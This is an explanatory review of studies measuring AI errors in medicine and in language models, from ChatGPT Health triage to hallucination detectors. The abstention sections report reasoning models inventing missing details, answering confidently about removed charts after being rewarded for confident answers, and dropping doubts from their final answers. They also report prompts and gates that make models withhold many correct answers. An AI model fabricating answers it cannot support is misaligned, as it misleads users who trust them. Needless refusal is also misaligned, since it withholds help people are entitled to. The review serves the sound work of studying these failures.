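OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of its *triage*, the sorting of patients by urgency, based on 960 responses collected within four days of the launch. *Under-triage* means recommending less urgent care than a patient needs, so an under-triaged emergency is a missed case.

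The team wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. Each had two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results, for a total of 60 vignettes. The team then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's sex and race (Black or white), whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading remark, such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious.

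Three physicians from the team independently used clinical guidelines to decide the correct level of urgency for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half of the vignettes. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct answer.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
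| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergency cases (52%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 65% of its responses to non-urgent cases, mostly by suggesting an appointment, and sent none of those patients to an emergency department.

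The 52% comes from only two conditions: an asthma attack that had not responded to four uses of an inhaler, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. One ChatGPT Health response described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. All five ketoacidosis misses came from the version with laboratory results, which the system tended to classify as mild.

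Sixteen variants of one vignette do not represent 16 different patients, and the miss rate depends heavily on which emergencies the test includes. Without the asthma cases, the rate would be 5 in 32, or 16%. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, and ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the rate to 17%. The study therefore provides good evidence that the system failed on particular emergencies, but it does not estimate the share of all users' emergencies that the system would miss.

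Vignettes are better suited to testing what changes an answer. Where two triage levels were acceptable, a misleading remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though 30 of the 32 shifted answers were still acceptable. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the results were compatible with an under-triage rate anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients.

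One scenario described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, only four of the 14 vignettes ever triggered the banner. It appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought about a method than for those who had.

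### OpenAI's reply and a re-run with other formats

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company also said the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of users had access to it. The study's prompt did rule out such a conversation, because it required the system to choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first.

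Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much this mattered. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They used only the variant of each vignette with a white male patient, no misleading remark and no obstacle to care. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette in a patient's words without changing the facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

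| Wording and answer format | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged, four vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Letting the models answer freely raised the measured rate of missed emergencies, the opposite of what OpenAI's reply would suggest. But every miss was an answer scored as C, and the advice was more urgent than a C implies. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The grader models scored only the main recommendation, not the conditional advice to go to the emergency department. A physician reviewed 23 answers, many of them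 chosen because they were hard to score, and rated 20 as safe.

In a separate test using the researchers' own asthma case, the letter format did cause misses. GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose it, yet both recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text runs. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The format may therefore have contributed to ChatGPT Health's misses, but it cannot explain all of them. On the asthma vignette with test results, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 responses. The six models were tested on only one variant, but ChatGPT Health got that variant wrong too. Since the format was the same, the difference must come from the system. ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than most of those in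 the re-run.

The six models under-triaged the asthma vignette without test results in 8 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in all 12 with free text in the patient's wording, but here the answer key may be wrong. The physician who reviewed the answers did not agree that either asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay care for someone with rising carbon dioxide, but only the version with test results mentions carbon dioxide. One reviewer against three does not settle the question, which affects 28 of the 33 misses.

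OpenAI's point about follow-up questions also remains untested. About 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, and 37% asked the patient a question, but nobody replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted replies, which they call the most important missing experiment in this field. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region.

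### What counts as a miss

Under-triage rates from different studies are hard to compare, even when the cases come from real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates from 2% (9 of 581) to 17.2% (151 of 877). The study with the lowest rate counted only under-triage that could have caused harm, which may explain much of the gap. In another study, 14 of 126 assessments were under-triaged, but none involved life-threatening symptoms.

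Results also depend on the grader. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a language model rated two triage tools for patients more strictly than clinicians did and often disagreed with the clinicians' ratings. Giving the model reference answers from clinicians improved agreement for one tool, particularly on the diagnosis and recommended urgency.

A system's stated confidence does little to help find the cases it misses. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used a similar four-level scale and asked each chatbot how confident it was. The chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and stated high confidence each time. They stated high confidence in 95.6% of all 1,665 ratings, so a nurse who reviewed only the less confident ratings would have seen about 4% of the total and caught none of the misses.

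### When the system can ask questions

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes how Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of clinical experts who decide what to ask about the patient's history, then which tests to order, and revise their working diagnosis as results arrive. In the test, published in *Science* in October 2026, the system first received limited information about a patient. A language model called the Gatekeeper held the full record and released details on request, and another model compared the system's final diagnosis with the documented one.

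According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80.3% of 325 emergency department cases. Generalist physicians averaged 36.1% on the journal cases when they could consult reference materials, and 46.8% on the emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives 22% for physicians who worked on the journal cases without reference materials. The physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would normally call in specialists for cases this unusual.

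MAI-DxO still missed about one in six diagnoses among the journal cases and one in five among the emergency cases. Some of its advantage comes from how it organises the work. In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), running a model inside MAI-DxO raised the model's accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points. The journal cases are public, so models could have seen some of them in training. This is less of a concern with hospital records.

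These results do not show that follow-up questions would have prevented ChatGPT Health's misses, because MAI-DxO was tested on naming a disease and ChatGPT Health on judging urgency. ChatGPT Health identified the asthma attack and the ketoacidosis but rated them as less urgent than they were. Each case in Microsoft's test also had a documented diagnosis, so the test provides little evidence of how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in a healthy person.

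The Gatekeeper also answers questions from a complete medical record, which a worried person at home cannot do. According to OpenAI, more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information, OPB reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford-led team, Bean, Payne and colleagues, gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked them what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. The team randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home.

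When given the ten scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. They left out important details and did not always adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and received opposite advice.

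This study is the best evidence here on OpenAI's argument because participants could talk with the chatbot for as long as they liked. Its results do not support the idea that conversation alone prevents missed cases. However, the models were already old when the results came out, and newer ones may ask better questions. Participants were also imagining an illness, so they could not notice a symptom that the description left out. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will assess them independently.

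### Omissions in clinical notes

Omissions from a text are also misses. Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians compare 450 consultation notes written by a language model with transcripts of the consultations. The clinicians marked invented and omitted content, and called an error major if it could affect diagnosis or treatment.

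| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |

There were nine times as many omissions as inventions, although the omission rate was only a little more than twice the invention rate. The rates have different denominators, because inventions are counted as a share of the sentences in the note and omissions as a share of the sentences in the much longer transcript. An invention was more likely to be major (44% against 17%), but the average note contained 0.64 major omissions and only 0.19 major inventions. A doctor reading through a note to check it could catch an implausible invention, but would have to remember the conversation to notice an omission.

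Omissions are also harder to define. A note is supposed to leave out most of what people say, so the count depends on what the clinicians thought belonged in it.

### What interval cancers reveal

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden measured missed cases by counting *interval cancers*, without relying on anyone's judgement of the original images. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last scheduled round. Many are found because a woman notices a lump.

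The trial randomly split 105,915 women between two ways of reading their scans. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). An earlier analysis found that the AI-supported method reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

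HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. These rates can be converted into numbers of women with interval cancer. Each method's sensitivity is then the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and the interval cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
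| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates, so the extra detections did not come at the price of more false alarms.

Some interval cancers are not misses, because the tumour started to grow after the scan. Random assignment should make such tumours about equally common in both groups, so any difference beyond chance is due to how the scans were read. The method still does not count a missed cancer that causes no symptoms before the next screening finds it.

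The trial was designed to show that reading with AI is not substantially worse, and it did. It is less certain whether reading with AI reduces interval cancers. A press release published by ecancer says that AI-supported screening cut later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%, but with only 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the control group, the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The release also reports fewer aggressive and advanced cancers, but those results rest on even fewer cases.

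Part of the rise in sensitivity comes from counting the extra detections as hits. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity would have risen to 78.4% even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds could help to separate the two groups.

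A trial like this measures what happens to patients when radiologists and software work together, which no set of vignettes can do. It provides much less information about why a particular cancer was missed. It is also slow. Women joined MASAI between April 2021 and December 2022, and the results on interval cancers appeared in January 2026.

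## Tests outside the intended domain

Some tests deliberately give a system inputs it was not built for, unlike the MASAI trial, which used breast-screening software for its intended job. Researchers keep the system fixed, change the input in a known way, and compare accuracy and confidence before and after. If both fall, low confidence can serve as a warning. If only accuracy falls, users get more wrong answers, given with the same confidence as before. This can happen in theory because a network's confidence can rise as inputs move away from its training data.

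### From one hospital to another

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. They tested the networks on new images from the same two systems and on images from a third system in Indiana. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results for a network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai.

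| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network ranked patients in Indiana about as well as it did within either training hospital. It appears to have become much worse there only because its AUC of 0.931 on the two training hospitals' combined images is misleading. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images, so a network could score well on the combined set by recognising the hospital. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs showed, had an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right more than 99.9% of the time.

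To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the AUC rose on images from those two hospitals but not on images from Indiana.

Networks trained only at Mount Sinai or only at NIH performed worse at the other hospital. The AUC fell from 0.802 to 0.717 for the network trained at Mount Sinai and from 0.750 to 0.695 for the one trained at NIH. Neither was significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so a moderate drop could have gone undetected.

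The predicted probabilities were far less reliable than the rankings. If a network is well calibrated, the actual rate of disease rises by one percentage point for each point that the predicted probability rises. The actual rate rose by about 0.05 points when the Mount Sinai network was used on NIH images, and by about 10 points when the NIH network was used on Mount Sinai images. Much of this miscalibration probably comes from the difference in base rates, which developers can correct for if they know the new base rate.

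During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers of AI for detecting the disease in chest X-rays took their positive and negative images from separate sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did the same with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

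They then edited the images to find out what the networks were using. X-rays carry a marker showing left or right, and its style differed between the two sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image lowered the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image and raised them for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, probably because patients in the two collections were positioned differently.

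Researchers call a feature a *shortcut* if it predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A test at a new hospital cannot find every shortcut, because some also predict the label there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both collections, so if more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex to improve its score in both. Edited images can reveal this kind of shortcut, but someone first has to suspect the feature.

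*Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 classifier's AUC fell from 0.76 on its first set of patients to 0.67 on a second set from the same institution. The second set ran until January 2022, eleven months longer than the first. But the two periods overlapped for most of 2020, so changes over time may not be the only cause of the drop.

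Careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used classifiers each designed to detect one type of shortcut. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding more data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts, and that the problem is not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs.

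### Questions with no proper answer

Researchers can give a language model an unfamiliar input by asking it a question that has no proper answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer directly. It groups these questions into six kinds, shown here with made-up examples.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
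| Answer unknown | How many inhabited planets are there in the galaxy? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Out of date | Who won the election held after the model's training ended? |
| Subjective | What is the best city to live in? |
| Missing context | How many apples are left? |
| Unclear intent | What is the population of Springfield? |

Some of the questions come in pairs, each made up of an answerable mathematics or science problem and a copy from which the researchers removed everything before the final question. The original measures whether a model can solve the problem, and the copy measures whether it notices that necessary information is missing. A model counted as abstaining if it said "I don't know", asked for the missing information or pointed out a false premise.

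The 20 models, from 2024 and early 2025, included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They abstained on almost all questions in a set with unknown answers but on almost none in a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, so differences in pretraining could not explain the result. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training emphasises. When a question lacked necessary information, they often invented it and gave a definite answer.

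The likely cause is the reward used in training. The researchers could test each training stage of Tülu 3, a family of models, because its developers released a copy after each one. Learning from examples and from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, reduced it. If every training problem has a checkable answer, training never rewards abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive in accuracy scores.

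Letting one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signals of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Using doubts in the written reasoning to detect unanswerable questions produces false alarms, because the reasoning also contains doubts about questions that do have answers. This was a particular problem with s1.1, whose developers had trained it to interrupt itself with "Wait" and check its work.

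The grader was a small language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. The comparison of reasoning and ordinary models covers only two pairs, both much weaker than current models. But newer models can still have trouble with missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that, in simulated health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 and was worse at asking when information might be missing. Its overall score on the same criteria rose from 94.5% to 96.6%, so the average did not show the decline.

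### Missing images and broken tools

Removing an input completely makes the right response easier to define. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a test that removed all the charts from a set of questions about them. The company's earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI suggested that reasoning models may learn this behaviour in training, where a confident answer can earn a high reward.

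The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives these failure rates for the next two models:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image removed, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Image removed, lenient answer format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Every web request returns an error | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible programming task | 17.6% | 25.6% |

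A strict format is an instruction such as "Only output an integer", which leaves no room to mention that the image is missing. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to such instructions, which GPT-5.2 followed more strictly than its predecessor. Strict formats don't explain all of it, because GPT-5.2's failure rate also rose by about 20 points when the format was lenient. Strict formats are common in practice. A program that uses a model to read numbers from charts will usually ask for the number alone, and may use it without anyone checking it first.

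Some of the programming failures are less serious. When a task did not match the code it was supposed to change, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI considers this arguably benign because the model did not falsely report success. When a model invents a reading from a missing chart, the answer does not show the user that the chart was missing.

### Tools with a declared scope

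Many products use a general language model for a narrow job. A railway company, for example, may want its assistant to answer only questions about its own tickets. Testing such a limit requires requests both inside and outside the scope, since an assistant that refused everything would pass a test made up only of outside requests. The most informative requests are close to the boundary. A question about another railway's refund rules is a harder test than one about chest pain, because it resembles the questions the assistant should answer.

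Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a scope in which a model should answer only from the text it is given. The test had five kinds of question, with ten of each. In the first kind, the text contained the answer. In the other four, the model should abstain because the text was absent or irrelevant, two sources contradicted each other, the text was on the right topic but lacked the answer, or the user demanded a confident answer that the text could not support.

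Hintsanen compared two ways of making a model abstain. One was an instruction to do so when the evidence was insufficient. The other was a separate gate that calculated a support deficit,

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3,

and blocked the answer if *S* was above 0.55. *A* is the share of three attempts that agree, *P* is the similarity between the answers to the original question and to a paraphrase, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the text. The table shows the number of errors that GPT-4o-mini made.

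| Ten questions of each kind | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the text, but model refused | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No relevant text, but model answered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sources conflict, but model answered | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Answer not in the text, but model answered | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| User demands confidence, and model answered | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gate failed on conflicting sources because a model that picks one side can be perfectly consistent. For example, an answer with *A* = 0.67, *P* = 0.46 and *C* = 0.26 has a deficit of 0.54, which is just low enough to pass.

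Hintsanen recommends combining the instruction with the gate, but for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o the combination did no better than the instruction alone. The gate was more useful for GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that follows instructions less reliably. In a second test of 100 questions with no accompanying text, GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 with only the instruction and on all 100 with both. That test counted every answer as an error, even if it was true.

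The number of answerable questions refused depends on how often users ask something outside the scope. In the main test, 40 of the 50 questions called for abstention, and the combined method raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62% to 98%. If only five requests in 100 called for abstention in ordinary use, and the error rates stayed the same, the unaided model would give about 2.4 unsupported answers per 100 requests. The combined method would give none but would refuse about 9.5 questions it could have answered, so its accuracy would be about 90%, against 98% for the unaided model. It would be worth using only if an unsupported answer were at least four times as harmful as an unnecessary refusal. The refusal rate is based on one refusal in ten answerable questions, so the real ratio could be very different.

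### Changing abstention by instruction and reward

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured this downside on a larger scale. All their questions had correct answers, and many were about little-known people and things. In the prompt, they told the model to state its confidence and that it would score 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The prompt also listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. They used the scores only in the prompt, not to train the model.

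Whenever a model abstained, the researchers made it guess anyway. This showed how many correct answers it had withheld.

| Model and prompt | Coverage | Wrong among answered | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, question only | 97% | 53.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, told it may say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, question only | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% |
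| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told it may say "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 12.1% |

The simpler prompt made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of its correct answers. With I-CALM, the model withheld far fewer, but more than a third of the answers it gave were wrong. The simpler prompt was useless for the older Llama 3 8B, which then answered only 0.2% of the questions.

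Zong and colleagues scored abstention by subtracting the share of correct answers withheld from the share of wrong answers withheld. I-CALM beat the strongest comparable method by an average of 28.7% on this measure, but most of that came from a 78% gain for Llama 3 8B. For GPT-5 mini, it scored 8% worse than withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence.

The models also did not follow the announced scores closely. Under these scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the answer is more than 70% likely to be right. Yet only 64.5% of the answers GPT-5 mini gave under I-CALM were right. It averaged about 0.34 points per question under the announced rule, less than the 0.40 it would have scored by always abstaining. With the simpler prompt, it would have averaged about 0.45 points under the same rule.

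In the version of the experiment without a list of principles, raising the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 hardly changed the share of given answers that were wrong, which went from 41.8% to 42.5%. At a penalty of 100, a model following the rule would have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 reduced the share of wrong answers to 28.5%, but the share of correct answers withheld rose from about 10% to 32%. A developer can therefore use announced scores to make a model more or less cautious, but cannot rely on the model to apply the threshold that the scores imply.

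Asking for a confidence figure prevented excessive caution. Without that request, GPT-5 mini's coverage under I-CALM fell from 56% to 25%. All these results concern short factual questions, so they do not show whether the prompt would help with questions that have a missing image or a false premise.

### Does a general-purpose model have a domain?

The makers of a self-driving car can list the roads and weather it is built for, but a chatbot accepts questions on any subject. One could therefore object that nothing is outside a chatbot's domain and that all its errors are ordinary.

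The objection is only partly right, because some limits apply in every subject. A model cannot read an image it has not received, and without a search tool it has no information about events after its training. Kirichenko and colleagues used the second limit to label some of their questions. They counted a question as unanswerable if its correct answer had changed since the end of the most recent model's training data. Such limits can be tested as precisely as a change of hospital.

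Limits on subject matter are harder to define. Zong and colleagues describe an injured person who asks how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched legal dramas should say "I don't know", while a friend who has just filed a claim in the same court might reasonably answer. A corporate lawyer who is not licensed in that jurisdiction may break professional rules by answering, even correctly. Whether someone should answer therefore depends on the question, their role, their evidence and the stakes.

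Hintsanen's test suggests that the domain could be defined as whatever the supplied text supports. This works for an assistant that answers from company documents, but it would prevent a general chatbot from giving correct answers from memory. Another option is to set a minimum probability of being right, as I-CALM's scores do. That requires no list of subjects, but it depends on the model being less confident when a question is unfamiliar, and the COVID-19 and missing-image tests give reason to doubt that it is. A company that builds a product on a general model can also choose the subjects itself. The railway's assistant then has a domain even though the underlying model does not, and the company can test whether the assistant stays within it.

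## How well people and automatic detectors catch errors

If a model answers when it should have abstained, the person reading the answer or an automatic detector has to catch the error. A detector is a program that scores each answer for signs of error.

### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a detector that needs no reference answers. The software asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, which a second model decides. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is

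*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …).

The table shows some possible results when a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" five times.

| Answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra five times | 5 | 0 |
| Canberra three times, Sydney once, Melbourne once | 3, 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| Five different cities | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.61 |
| Sydney five times | 5 | 0 |

The grouping matters because a model can give the same answer in different words. A measure based on exact wording would treat "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" as three different answers and show uncertainty where there is none. Comparing two answers, as in the open-rubric experiment, is a simpler version of this idea.

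The method cannot catch the error in the last row, because a model that always answers "Sydney" gets the same score as one that always answers "Canberra". Müller and colleagues point out that all detectors based on inconsistency miss errors that a model makes consistently.

### What a detector's score means

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, which is the same metric as the AUC in the pneumonia tests. Here it measures how well the detector's error scores rank wrong answers above right ones, and 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

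*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four very small open models. Having the model rate its confidence in each of its claims from 1 to 10 worked best, with an AUROC of 0.688. Measuring agreement among five answers came second, at 0.638. A detector with an AUROC of 0.688 that flags 20% of the right answers will flag about 44% of the wrong ones, if the error scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

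In this test, semantic entropy gave slightly higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, the opposite of what it is meant to do. Cherif attributes this to the small models repeating common misconceptions when they were wrong and varying their answers more when they were right. He reversed the scores of semantic entropy and two other methods before reporting their results. Someone using a detector on new answers could not do this without first labelling some of them, and the reversal did not help every model. On science questions, semantic entropy's AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B, the largest of the four models, was 0.307 after the reversal and would have been 0.693 without it.

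The highest score for any single combination of method, model and subject, 0.915, is also weak evidence. It came from the science questions. The models got 93% of those questions wrong, so they averaged only three or four right answers each to compare with the wrong ones.

### Tests that made detectors look better than they were

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many have labelled answers using ROUGE, a program that measures word overlap with a reference answer. In the version described in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), an answer counts as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. Suppose the reference answer is "Paris". The reply "It is Paris" scores 0.5 and passes, but "The answer to your question is Paris" scores 0.25 and counts as a hallucination, only because it is longer. A detector that responds to length will therefore appear to detect errors.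 The paper found that simple measures of answer length often did as well as elaborate detectors.

The researchers replaced ROUGE with GPT-4o-mini, a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows the AUROC of three detectors on answers from the open model Mistral 7B to questions people typed into Google.

| Detector | Labels from ROUGE | Labels from the grader model |
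|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer was to the model) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore (how much the internal states behind several answers vary) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper gives the fall in perplexity's score as 45.9%, but this is a percentage of the lower score. The fall is 31% of the original score. The size of the problem also depended on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average scores of perplexity and semantic entropy over three sets of questions hardly changed.

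The grader model's labels are better than ROUGE's but imperfect. Three people checked 200 answers and judged 74% of those the grader model had marked as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 40% of those ROUGE had marked. The sample deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the grader model disagreed, so neither figure applies to ordinary answers. The grader model also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a detector could score well partly by recognising "I don't know".

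*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports a different flaw in four of six widely used tests. In these tests, the text given to the model already contains both a correct answer and an invented one. A program that only compared the wording of the two answers, with no access to the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on one test and between 0.69 and 0.89 on the other three. A detector that reads the model's internal states could therefore do well by picking up differences in wording.

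In the other two tests, models wrote their own answers, which were then labelled. On RAGTruth, where human experts had marked statements that the supplied documents did not support, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. The researchers ran the full set of methods on only one model and held out a fifth of the 500 answers for testing. With about 100 test answers, a weak but real ability to detect errors could look like chance.

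### Signals inside the model

Two methods did much better on the other test, HaluBench, with an AUROC of about 0.91. Both were *probes*, small classifiers trained on a model's *activations* (the numbers its layers compute as they process text). People or programs first label a set of answers as right or wrong, and the probe learns which patterns of activation go with errors. Methods that did not use labels stayed near chance. An automated grader had labelled the HaluBench answers, so the probes may partly have learned to predict the grader's judgements.

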